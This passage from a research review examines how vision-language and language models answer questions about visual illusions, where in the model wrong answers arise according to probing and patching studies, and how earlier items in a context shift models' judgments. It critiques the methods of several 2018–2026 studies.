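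When instructed to report only what it directly perceived, GPT-5 mostly stopped answering "the same" for illusion figures, including those whose targets were equal. Its average fell from 50% to 40%, so the results don't show that it became better at telling the figures apart. Nor did it prefer "different" in general, because it was still right about every original control. People given the same instruction would also call the equal lines different, because the lines look unequal to them. The instruction may have changed the question from how long the lines are to how long they look.

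Most other models showed a smaller version of this trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gained 23 points of accuracy on the changed figures and lost 21 on the originals. Three small Qwen models improved on both, by 2 to 26 points. Drawing alignment marks or grids over the figures had the opposite effect to the instruction. Averaged over all 15 models, accuracy rose by 6 points on the originals and fell by 5 on the changed figures, as if the marks made the models more likely to answer "the same".

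A 2026 competition based on VI-Probe allowed prompting and image editing but no training. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shortcuts*, used only a prompt, which told the model to compare the targets without estimating lengths or angles, ignore the background and question its initial answer. Their system correctly judged 70% of the original figures and 68% of the changed ones. Another team scored 83% on the originals but only 35% on the changed figures.

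Editing the pictures worked better. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, wrote a separate procedure for each type of illusion. For the Ebbinghaus figure, they cut out the two central circles and laid a mirror image of one over the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring. With the edited pictures, tailored prompts and a majority vote over five answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 98.6% of the original figures and 82.4% of the changed ones. On a smaller sample, accuracy reportedly rose from 62.75% with a plain question to 98.41% with the full method. That comparison may not be exact, because 98.41% is 62 out of 63 images, while the simpler methods' scores all match whole numbers of images out of 51.

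Cutting out the circles turns an illusion figure back into a control, so the result confirms that the model can compare the targets when nothing surrounds them, but not that it learned to ignore the inducers. Some prompts also changed the response criterion. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the model was to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave a Gemini model tools for drawing on the picture. In the Hering illusion, straight lines over a fan of rays look bowed. When a line really was bowed, the model usually drew a correct straight reference line next to it, but often still reported that the line was straight, even though the new picture clearly showed the gap between them. Wang and Wang suggest that nearly all the illusion pictures in the training data show genuine illusions, so a model learns that anything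 resembling the Hering figure has straight lines.

Such an expectation would be reasonable for ordinary web images, but it should lose influence as the visible evidence against it grows, just as the preference for slow motion does in Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson's estimator. GPT-5's accuracy on changed illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength, which is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of expectation against evidence.

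### "Is longer" and "looks longer"

Many earlier studies left unclear whether a question was about the picture's actual properties or how it appears to a viewer. Shinozaki and colleagues asked about each separately. They used 14 illusions after dropping the Ponzo figure, because only 29% of their 52 human participants saw a difference in it. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for people, who were often wrong about the actual colours.

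The researchers then took the illusions that each model had got entirely right and showed it versions in which the targets really differed, in the direction of the illusion. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly in 14% of cases and Claude 3.5 in none. The models nearly always identified which target appeared larger or lighter, but answered that the two were actually the same. They had apparently learned the textbook explanation, that the targets look different but are the same, and applied it to figures that only resembled the textbook one. However, the inducers may have had little effect on Claude 3.5, since it did almost as badly on the plain controls.

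Watanabe made the wording of the question the main variable. His 25 illusions each came in a normal version, a version with the inducers reversed and a control without them. He asked about each image at eight levels of an instruction ladder. For the Müller-Lyer lines, the levels were:

| Level | What the model is told | What it is asked |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Falsely, that the line that should look shorter is the longer one | Which looks longer? |
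| 0 | Nothing | Which looks longer? |
| 1 | Not to be fooled by appearances | Which looks longer? |
| 2 | Nothing | Which is actually longer? |
| 3 | That this is an illusion | Which looks longer? |
| 4 | That it is an illusion of length | Which looks longer? |
| 5 | The name of the illusion | Which looks longer? |
| 6 | That the lines are equally long | Which looks longer? |

Watanabe collected 460,800 answers about 300 images from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each tested with and without reasoning before the answer.

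The share of illusion answers alone could mislead, because a model may prefer the word "top" or recognise the figure. For the 13 illusions with two sides to choose from, Watanabe therefore computed

D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

over the normal and reversed images together. Reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other line. A model that always says "top" is then right about the direction of the illusion in one version and wrong in the other, and gets 0.5. A model whose answers follow the inducers gets more.

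The other 12 illusions have yes/no questions, such as whether a figure seems to move. Their measure is

Δ = P(illusion answer | normal or reversed) − P(illusion answer | control)

A model that answers "yes, it moves" whenever it recognises the general shape gets a Δ of zero. Watanabe calls an illusion stimulus-driven if the confidence interval for its D lies above 0.5 or the confidence interval for its Δ lies above 0.

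| Setting | Illusion answers, "actually" | Illusion answers, told the truth | Mean D, neutral question | Mean D, told the truth | Stimulus-driven, told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, reasoning off | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, reasoning on | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, reasoning off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, reasoning on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

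Changing "looks" to "actually" in the question almost eliminated the illusion answers. Neither naming the illusion nor stating the truth reduced them. When the question was about appearance, only a warning not to be fooled had a clear effect, perhaps because it made the models read the question as being about physical length.

Sonnet's answers followed the inducers perfectly on some figures, including the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions, but stayed near chance on the Ponzo figure. Haiku without reasoning gave the illusion answer 71% of the time, but on average its answers barely followed the inducers, so the raw share would have been very misleading.

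### Does knowing the truth change the answer?

People who measure the Müller-Lyer lines and find them equal still see one as longer. In 1999 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the term cognitive impenetrability to mean that what a person knows or believes cannot alter the output of their early visual system. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl defended a similar view in 2016 against many reported effects of knowledge on perception. The persistence of illusions is standard evidence for impenetrability, because the appearance stays the same even when it conflicts with what the person knows.

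The persistence of illusion answers at the top of Watanabe's ladder looks similar. But Watanabe points out that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data can't separate the two explanations. I would be surprised if they could, since knowing that the lines are equal is no reason to change an answer about how they look. A blind person who had read about the illusion and was told that the lines are equal could still correctly reply that the one with outward fins looks longer. The wording also makes models more likely to pick one of the lines, because asking which line looks longer "even so" implies that one of them does.

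The false statement at the bottom of the ladder is a harder test because it gives the model a reason to name the other line. On the illusion images, 81% to 87% of side answers still named the illusion side. On the control images, Sonnet named the line that the false statement favoured in 84% of its side answers. So something about the illusion images, which could be a visual impression or a well-learned fact about the figure, outweighed a statement that Sonnet otherwise tended to follow. Haiku without reasoning tended to name the line that the statement didn't favour even on the controls, so its answers can't be interpreted this way.

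### Figures answered by their shape

Watanabe's controls also showed clear cases of recognition. For four figures, both models gave the illusion answer in at least 90% of cases when the element that induces the illusion was missing. They called the Fraser figure a spiral after its twist was removed, and reported movement in versions of the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern that should look still. They also reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure whose notched discs faced outward and so suggested no triangle. Sonnet reported a triangle more often for this version than for the real Kanizsa figure. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models gave their own answers.

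The fifth figure was the rotating snakes, a still pattern that seems to turn. Both models described a control version as rotating, but only Haiku's answers about direction were unrelated to the pattern. With reasoning, Sonnet's answers nearly always matched the direction predicted by the order of light and dark (D = 0.99 for the neutral question). Without reasoning, its D was 0.61.

The answers do depend on the stimulus, as Watanabe infers from such results, but a model could still be using recalled knowledge. The rule for which fin direction makes a line look longer is as well documented as the illusion itself, and it applies equally to a reversed figure. A model only has to detect which way the fins point and apply the rule. D cancels a preference for one side, and new drawings prevent a model from relying on memorised images, but neither rules out a memorised rule.

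*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to pick one of two identical targets at random. In a few trials with the Ebbinghaus figure, Kimi-k2.5 explained that it had picked the dot among the larger circles because that dot appeared larger. People see that dot as smaller, as textbooks report. Kimi therefore can't have recalled its answer from a correct description of the illusion, though it may have garbled one.

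### Do the studies disagree?

VI-Probe suggests that models ignore what is in the picture, while the instruction ladder suggests that they can report it accurately. Sun and colleagues tested systems from 2025 and Watanabe tested two that are about a year newer, but the larger difference is in the stimuli. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control images, where three of the four settings detected at least 99% of them. In the questions about length, the two lines were equal whenever inducers were present, so a model that had memorised only that the lines in such figures are equal would get every "actually longer" question right.

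Those questions correspond to VI-Probe's original figures, on which GPT-5 also did very well. GPT-5 failed when a figure had both inducers and a real difference, a combination that Watanabe did not test. The two sets of results are compatible, and Sonnet 5.5 might still fail on VI-Probe's changed figures. It might also pass, since it compared plain targets much better than the 2025 models did.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues found that larger models gave more humanlike answers, whereas Sun and colleagues found that the larger Claude models called equal targets equal more often than the smaller one did. The wording of the questions accounts for this apparent conflict too. A model may first learn that the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure look different and later that they are equal, and a question such as "Are the lines the same?" doesn't specify whether to report how the lines look or their actual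 lengths.

A psychometric function measured with the inducers in place could distinguish between the explanations. Bunce and colleagues found that the arrows shift the point of subjective equality in people. If a model has a comparable visual bias, its curve should shift sideways but keep its S shape. If it recalls that the lines are equal, it should answer "same" across a wide range of real differences. If it recalls which line looks longer, it should keep naming that line even when the other is clearly longer. VI-Probe includes graded differences, but its questions are only about whether the targets are the same, so its results can't show the direction of an error.

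Researchers can also vary the inducers by degrees. In people, the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion depends on the length and angle of the fins, and Watanabe's drawing program lets researchers set both. A visual bias should change gradually with fin length and angle, whereas a recalled rule should produce much the same answer as long as the model recognises the figure. With open models, researchers can also find the layer where the real difference in line length stops affecting the answer.

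## Where in a vision-language model does the wrong answer arise?

A vision-language model that calls two unequal lines equal could have gone wrong at several stages. The vectors from its vision encoder may not carry the difference in length. They may carry a distorted difference, because the inducers change how the encoder represents the lines. Or they may carry the correct difference, but the language model overrides it, for example with a recalled fact about the figure.

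In most vision-language models, the encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so if rewording the question changes the answer, the change must come from the language model. If Claude's encoder works this way, the difference between the "looks longer" and "actually longer" answers in Watanabe's experiment arose in the language model. This doesn't show that the encoder's signal was accurate, though, because the models may have answered from memory.

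### What evidence would distinguish the three?

Researchers could train a probe to read the difference in length between two plain lines from the encoder's output, then apply it to Müller-Lyer figures without retraining. They could also shift the activations along the probe's direction, which changes the represented length and ideally nothing else.

| Source of the error | Difference that the probe reads | Effect of correcting the represented length |
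|---|---|---|
| Encoder loses the difference | Near zero, whatever the real difference | Corrects the answer |
| Encoder distorts the difference | Shifted in the direction of the illusion, and reversed when the arrowheads are | Corrects the answer |
| Language model overrides the difference | Accurate | Not applicable, and exaggerating the length does little |

Training the probe on plain lines keeps it from learning to correct for the illusion. Suppose outward fins always make the encoder represent a line as 10% too long. A probe trained on such figures with their true lengths would learn to subtract the 10%, so it would score very well and the distortion would go undetected.

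The patch also has to be narrow. Replacing all the image vectors with those for plain lines would probably correct the answer in all three cases, because it would remove the arrowheads, which might distort the length or let the model recognise the figure.

### Illusions in networks without language

An encoder can only be the source of a humanlike illusion if vision networks can produce one without language. Researchers reported the first clear cases in 2018. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the next frame of videos filmed with cap-mounted cameras at a theme park. When they gave it 20 identical copies of the rotating snakes figure, the frames it predicted contained rotation in the direction that people report. A control pattern with the same shapes and colours, which looks still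 to people, produced almost none.

The network had no descriptions of the illusion to recall, so learning to predict natural video was enough to produce it. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, showed that such learning isn't necessary. They predicted the same illusion from an array of standard motion detectors with a nonlinear response, such as saturation. Their model has no free parameters, and they count it as the fifth explanation of the illusion. Reproducing an illusion is therefore weak evidence about how a brain or a network produces it.

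In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained very small networks to remove noise or blur from photographs, or to correct for the colour of the lighting, then tested them on five brightness and colour illusions. In most of the illusions, two identical targets look different because of their surroundings. On the grey versions, the denoising and deblurring networks each reproduced four of the five illusions, and the lighting network reproduced three. In the Dungeon illusion, where the targets are squares within a grid, the deblurring and lighting networks shifted the targets in the wrong direction. The denoising network's effect on that figure disappeared when the targets grew from 4 to 8 pixels wide.

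The shifts can be large. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), two targets in a colour version of the Dungeon figure both had a red value of 0.58. A shallow network changed these values to 0.77 and 0.24, and a deeper one changed them to 0.77 and 0.27. Some influence from surrounding pixels is hard to avoid, because a network that removes noise has to estimate each pixel partly from its neighbours.

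### Inside denoising models

These early results concern the pictures that the networks produced. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) measured activations instead. They studied six denoising models, the type of network that many image generators use to turn noise into a picture, and compared them with networks trained to classify images. Their main stimuli were 35 colour illusions that Zhang, Pan and colleagues had used to test vision-language models. In each, two regions have the same colour but look different because of their surroundings. Matched controls show the objects on a plain white background.

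For each layer, Ranka and Chopra subtracted the average activation in one region from the average in the other. In a model trained on photographs of churches, the difference was strongest in the middle of the network, where its mean across pictures was 0.66 times its standard deviation (Cohen's d). The difference was roughly two to four and a half times as large for the illusion pictures as for the controls, but 35 pictures were too few to make this comparison reliable.

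All six denoising models peaked above 0.5 on this measure, while the classifiers peaked at or below 0.5. Ranka and Chopra conclude that training a network to denoise matters more than its architecture. For example, a denoising transformer reached 0.71, while a classifier with a similar design reached only 0.29. But one untrained copy of the denoising transformer reached 0.74. With 35 pictures, d has a standard error of about 0.17 if there is no effect, so the highest value among dozens of layers can easily exceed 0.3 by chance.

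To count as an illusion, a difference between the regions must also match what people report, because almost any network that combines information across an image will respond differently to identical patches in different surroundings. Ranka and Chopra therefore compared the activations with FLODOG, a computational model of human brightness perception. The correlation reached 0.78 at one layer for a grey contrast figure, but averaged about zero over the 35 colour pictures. FLODOG doesn't cover colour, so the near-zero average isn't evidence against a humanlike effect. But it also means that the comparison can't show whether the differences for the colour pictures, the main stimuli, go in the direction people report.

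The causal tests are more convincing. At one layer, Ranka and Chopra switched off the 140 channels (of 512) that differed most consistently between the two regions. This reduced the difference at a later layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for random sets of 140 channels. The 43.8% figure is too high because they chose the channels using the same pictures. When they left the test picture out of the selection, the median reduction was 21.8%.

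However, when Ranka and Chopra inserted activations from the illusion pictures into runs on the controls in four models, the colours in the resulting pictures did not measurably shift. A network can therefore respond to an illusion internally without showing it in its output. To trace a vision-language model's wrong answer to its encoder, researchers would have to find a distorted value there and show that the language model uses it.

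It is unclear how far these results apply to such encoders. Developers commonly train them to match pictures with captions, not to remove noise, and the classifiers in this study showed the weakest effects.

### A blue banana called yellow

The most extensive evidence for an override is in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026). They showed ten open vision-language models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. If a model answers "yellow", the encoder may not have preserved the blue, or the model's knowledge that bananas are usually yellow may have overridden it.

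They tracked the two competing answers through the layers with a method called the logit lens, which takes the last token's vector partway through the model and converts it into scores for words, as if it had come from the final layer. On average, the score for the true colour took a stable lead between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At the final layer, the true colour scored higher in 58% of the pictures for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2, and in 96% for the best models.

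The true colour therefore typically overtakes the expected one. In an override, the true colour would lead first and lose later. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the final gap between the two scores predicts how often a model succeeds (a rank correlation of 0.847 over seven models). But they count a success when the true colour has the higher final score, so the gap and the success rate measure nearly the same thing.

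The probes support their account better. A tenth of the way through the layers, probes could already recover the visual attribute with an AUC above 0.86 in every model. Their confidence was almost the same whether the final scores were higher for the true colour or the expected one. If the wrong answers came from the encoder losing colour information, the probes should have done worse on pictures where the expected colour scored higher.

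Two details weaken this. In their limitations section, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call for probes trained on specific attribute labels, so their own probes may have separated recoloured pictures from ordinary ones, perhaps partly by traces of the editing, instead of separating blue from yellow. It is also unclear how many of the failures were wrong answers, because InternVL2's final scores favoured the true colour in 58% of pictures, but its accuracy before steering was 83.6% on a held-out set from the same collection.

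### What does the patching show?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then ran nine of the models on the blue banana and inserted activations from a run on an ordinary yellow one, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis. Replacing the activations at every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the true colour to the usual one. Replacing them only at the text positions changed 0% to 2%, and replacing them only at the last position changed 0% to 1%. The image positions alone accounted for 70% to 100% of the full effect.

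They take this as evidence that the chosen layer plays a causal part in the decision. But each transformer layer works only from the previous layer's activations. Once every position holds activations from the yellow banana, the rest of the run should be the same as for that picture, for which "yellow" is the correct answer. The same would happen at any layer. Replacing the activations at all the image positions is also close to swapping the picture. The experiment confirms that the models use the image, but it doesn't show that anything overrides it.

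The tiny effect at the last position also depends on the layer. In layers after the one the researchers patched, the model could still copy the colour from the image positions. At the final layer, the last position alone determines the next word, so the same patch would have its full effect there. Zhu and colleagues saw this kind of shift when Mistral-7B added numbers. To test for an override, researchers could use only the pictures that a model gets wrong, find where the colour reaches the last position, and then remove the contributions of individual later components. If one of these components suppresses a correct "blue", removing its contribution should restore that answer.

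Steering helped less than one might expect if the model already had the correct answer and just wasn't using it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added the average difference between recoloured and ordinary pictures to the activations at all positions. This method and a more selective version of it raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points at the best of five layers. The largest gain was a net 11 pictures out of 293. For InternVL2, both methods worked best at layer 3 and gained at most 0.3 points at the crossover. Strengthening an early colour signal could help whether the signal was too weak or was being overridden by prior knowledge, so the gains don't favour either explanation.

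Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used narrower patches. They asked five models whether certain objects were in a picture, added enough noise to the image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance, and then restored one component at a time to its value from the run without noise. They found a group of components that had a larger effect when a model reported an absent object. Scaling down these components' outputs reduced such reports by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. It also reduced errors about relations between objects but not about their attributes, so these components may have little to do with mistakes about colour or length.

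Even a proven override for bananas would not show that one occurs with illusions. A blue banana doesn't look yellow to anyone, so the picture conflicts only with general knowledge. It resembles a Müller-Lyer figure whose lines really differ, for which GPT-5's answers suggested recall, but the banana picture has no inducer that could distort the encoder's signal. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tested pictures that reversed the usual sizes of two objects, which is closer to a length illusion. When they asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, agreement with the original results fell to about 50%, so the models may partly have been responding to keywords.

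### Probing an illusion figure

Very few studies have examined a vision-language model's activations while it processes an illusion. Sun and colleagues plotted a large Qwen2.5-VL model's vectors for their illusion figures and found that the vectors separated clearly by the strength of the change. The vectors therefore contain at least some information about the change, but the plots don't show whether that information is accurate or whether the model uses it. No one seems to have published a patching experiment on a classical illusion in such a model.

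The closest study is *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026). A short sloping line in the lower left of the figure points exactly at the top one of 11 dots on the right. Only 6 of 131 people chose that dot. The average choice was position 4.65, counting from the top, possibly because people see nearly horizontal lines as even closer to horizontal. Five vision-language models also chose dots that were too low. The models probably weren't recalling this particular illusion, because the figure is obscure and none of the four models the researchers asked could name it.

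In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, probes on the encoder recovered the angle of the line with an average error of 2.2° and the correct dot to within 0.6 of a dot, but the model's answers were off by 4 to 6 dots. The logit lens showed the correct digit, "1", as the top candidate around layers 35 to 45 of 64, with a probability of 0.4 to 0.5. In later layers "5" replaced it, but only when the sentence the model had to complete required a visual judgment. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the late layers override a correct answer. This is the pattern an override should produce, unlike the crossover in the banana study.

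These results have other possible explanations. The probes were trained on 68 similar drawings with known angles, so they could have learned to undo a regular distortion. The early lead of "1" might also be unrelated to the line, since "1" is a very common digit and a natural label for the top dot. The test used only one figure, and its correct answer was always 1.

The final answers could reflect a preference for certain numbers. Qwen's average answer was about 5.2 when it counted from the top and 5.4 when it counted from the bottom, although the two numbers for any one dot must add up to 12. People were not fully consistent either, since their answers added up to 11.0, but they gave clearly different numbers for the two directions. The correct dot is also at the end of the column, so every error must go in the same direction as human errors. A model that ignored the line and always chose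 the middle dot would score 5 on the study's illusion scale, and three of the five models scored between 4.9 and 5.2.

In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked models for the slant of surfaces covered in random dots, a task with no famous figure and no conflicting knowledge. People underestimate the slant but judge it in a graded way, whereas the models mostly repeated a few answers, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the slant. Probes could recover the slant from the vectors that the language model receives, so the encoder had not lost it. The language model had not learned to turn the signal into a number, and fine-tuning reduced one small model's average error from 48.3° to 4.7°.

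A figure whose line points at the eighth dot would help separate these explanations. A humanlike bias towards the horizontal would move the answer further down, while a preference for 5 or for the middle dot would move it up. If the middle layers contain the correct answer, the logit lens should show "8" as the top answer there instead of "1".

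## How do earlier items in the context change a model's judgments?

When several trials share one conversation, earlier items can change how a model judges the next one. The same happens in people, whose nervous systems take time to recover from a stimulus. A model's weights do not change between trials, so deleting an earlier item from the context removes its effect completely. Researchers can also change the answer the model gave on the last trial while keeping the stimulus the same, which they can't do with a person's memory.

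### Five effects of earlier items

Priming pulls later responses towards an earlier item, and a repulsive aftereffect pushes them away from it. In an example from *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (2025), people who look briefly at a happy face see the next faces as happier, but after a long look they see a neutral face as slightly angry. Prolonged exposure also causes repulsive aftereffects for orientation, colour and the number of objects, according to *A Bayesian and efficient observer model*.

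*Electrocortical N400 Effects of Semantic Satiation* defines semantic satiation as the temporary loss of a word's meaning after many repetitions. *The Mechanism of Word Satiation in Tibetan Reading* summarises earlier experiments in which a word primed related words after a few repetitions, but had no effect or the reverse effect after many. *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception* describes a study in which 30 repetitions were enough to shrink the difference between the brain's responses to related and unrelated words.

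Serial dependence is a pull towards the previous item in a series of judgments. In people it seems to depend on making a decision. *Laws of concatenated perception* (Pascucci, Mancuso and colleagues, 2019) found that when people reproduced the tilt of a pattern, their previous responses predicted their errors better than the previous stimuli did. When the previous stimulus had needed no decision, judgments were mostly pushed away from it. *Attractive and repulsive effects of sensory history concurrently shape visual perception* (Moon and Kwon, 2022) found that attraction and repulsion act on the same judgment, so a small overall bias can be the sum of two large opposing ones.

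People overestimate the small stimuli in a series and underestimate the large ones. This regression to the mean depends on the whole series rather than the last item. According to *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*, the effect is stronger in series with larger values, and the average response to the same stimulus changes with the range it appears in. *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* explains both regression to the mean and serial dependence as a sensible use of prior knowledge, which should count for more when the senses are less reliable.

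### Repeating a word up to thirty times

Language models show priming. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024), a sentence such as "The girl gave the boy the ball" made another sentence with the same structure more likely, and less expected structures had larger effects, as they do in people. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) reports that repeating a noun also made it more likely in small models trained on speech to children. The effect was about half as large in the best models as in the worst, but repetition did not make the noun less likely in any of them.

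Much heavier repetition can have a different result. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, began prompts with up to 30 copies of a noun and measured the noun's probability in one of two places. One was directly after the copies. The other was at the end of a new clause, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". Directly after the copies, the probability rose with each addition and levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models that Wang tested there. One clause later, it usually rose and then fell:

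| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability after 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 3 | 0.668 | 0.372 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

Wang reports the rise and fall in all 13 models tested. Wang measures how far each word's probability falls from its peak to its value after 30 copies, as a share of the peak. The average drop ranged from 14% in SmolLM2-1.7B to 73% in Qwen2.5-14B. However, this measure can't be negative, because the peak is the highest of a set of values that includes the one after 30 copies. Any unevenness in the curves therefore gives a positive average. The same problem affects Wang's tests in Spanish, Chinese, German and French, where all 42 combinations of model, language and sentence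 showed a drop. The average curves are better evidence, and they turned down before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models and in 30 of the 42 combinations.

To find the cause, Wang tested four models with the 30 copies of the noun replaced or removed. The noun's probability fell below 0.001 with random words, 30 copies of "table" or no block. With words related in meaning, it was between 0.012 and 0.031, compared with 0.042 to 0.260 after 30 copies of the noun. The related words did make the noun's synonyms more likely, with a combined probability of 0.10 to 0.32. Wang concludes that the effect comes from exact repetition of the noun, not from the length of the block or from repetition in general.

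These replacements all remove the noun from the prompt, so they explain why its probability rises but not why it falls again. A better test of length would keep three copies of the noun and add 27 other words. Wang shortened the block to three copies, but this changes both the length and the number of copies. Shortening the block clearly raised the noun's probability in two of the four models and lowered it in OLMo-2-7B, where the probability peaks at ten copies.

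In three models that predict the next word, attention to the block rose as it grew, even though the noun became less likely. Wang measured the attention from the point of prediction back to the copies, using ten words. Between three copies and thirty, the share going to the whole block rose from about 11% to 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 6% to 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3% to 24% in OLMo-2-7B. It rose much less in ModernBERT-large, which fills in missing words instead. Each copy received less attention as the block grew. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the share per copy fell from 3.7% to about 1.6%. Wang did not intervene on the attention, so its role in the noun's falling probability is unknown.

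The curve has the same shape as human satiation, in which a few repetitions help and many don't, but Wang does not claim that models undergo satiation. Human satiation concerns meaning and spreads to related words. *Revealing the mechanisms of semantic satiation with deep learning models* reports that repeating "apple" thirty times makes people slower to judge whether a banana is a fruit, but not whether a chair is. Wang measured how likely a word was to come next, which can fall even while the model still uses the word's meaning correctly. For instance, a model may learn from web pages that a long run of one word has little to do with the sentence after it. Asking a model whether apples and bananas are fruit after thirty copies of "apple" would be a closer test of satiation.

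### Rating amounts alone or together

Context can also change how a model uses a response scale. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate gains and losses of 20 pence to £12 on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents of the fitted power laws ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Since £12 is 60 times 20 pence, its rating would be only 4% higher with an exponent of 0.01 and about 4.5 times as high with an exponent of 0.37. Rating all the amounts in one prompt raised the exponents of gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5 to as much as 0.98, at which the rating for £12 would be about 55 times as high.

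The effect was just as large in a second experiment, in which the same two models rated percentage changes in a stock's price. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for separate prompts, 0.52 to 0.68 when the models could see their earlier ratings, and 0.98 to 0.99 when they rated all the changes together.

This is probably because a single amount doesn't show how to divide up the scale. A model asked only about winning 20 pence has no information that £12 is the largest amount it will have to rate, so it may give a typical rating for winning. When it is given the whole list, it can spread the ratings in proportion to the amounts. This is calibration of the answers, not adaptation, because the earlier amounts don't consistently attract or repel the rating of the next one. It also means that the low exponents don't measure an internal scale, even though they resemble the near-zero Stevens exponents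 for written numbers in models' activations.

The results with earlier ratings in view fit this explanation. Separate runs of the same model diverged, with some producing nearly straight lines and others almost a single step. The first few ratings, which vary by chance, probably set the scale for the rest of the run. The average exponents therefore describe few of the individual runs.

Comparison also removed much of the difference between how models rated gains and losses. In separate prompts, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. When the models rated everything together, the difference vanished in gpt-5-nano and slightly reversed in kimi-k2.5. The models' choices between gambles and sure amounts also showed little of this difference. Their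 own ratings didn't reliably predict those choices better than the amounts of money did, which is another reason not to treat a rating made in isolation as the model's settled valuation.

### Estimates pulled towards the middle

Ratings of feelings have no correct answers, so they can't show whether context makes a model more or less accurate. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduced BayesBench, a set of four estimation tasks with correct answers. Nine models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. For the first three tasks, the models received text, an image or both. In the text versions, typed characters represented the lines, and a list of moves described the path.

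Each task had three sessions with different but overlapping ranges of values. The prompt included earlier trials from the same session and the model's answers to them. If these trials affect a model's judgments, it should give different answers to the same stimulus in different sessions, as people do.

Ma and colleagues fitted several mathematical observers to the answers. The static Bayesian observer mixes the current stimulus xₜ with a fixed prior expectation μₚ:

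μₜ = (1 − w) · xₜ + w · μₚ, where w = τₚ / (τₚ + τₓ)

Here τₚ is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the prior, and τₓ is the precision of the measurement. The model's answer is μₜ plus random noise. If the prior expectation is 0.5 and its weight w is 0.2, the observer places a marker at 0.9 at 0.82 instead, and a marker at 0.1 at 0.18. Both answers shift toward 0.5, which is called regression to the mean. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* uses the same formula for people and explains that relying partly on the prior makes answers less variable, which can make up for the bias.

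The sequential observer, known as a Kalman filter, has no fixed expectation. It starts from its last estimate and updates it in four steps:

Pₜ⁻ = Pₜ₋₁ + q

Kₜ = Pₜ⁻ / (Pₜ⁻ + r)

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + Kₜ · (xₜ − μₜ₋₁)

Pₜ = (1 − Kₜ) · Pₜ⁻

P is the observer's uncertainty about its estimate, q is the uncertainty it adds between trials, and r is the variance of the measurement noise. The gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the new stimulus. If K is 0.8, the last estimate was 0.4 and the new stimulus is 0.6, the new estimate is 0.56. If K stays at 0.8, the previous stimulus has a weight of 0.16 in the current estimate and the one before that has a weight of 0.032, so this observer's serial dependence fades quickly.

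Llama 4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios regressed towards the middle, much as people's do. The static observer fitted these estimates best in one experiment, while the sequential observer best described GPT-5 Mini in another. Evidence for Bayesian behaviour was generally stronger with images than with text, and stronger in more accurate models.

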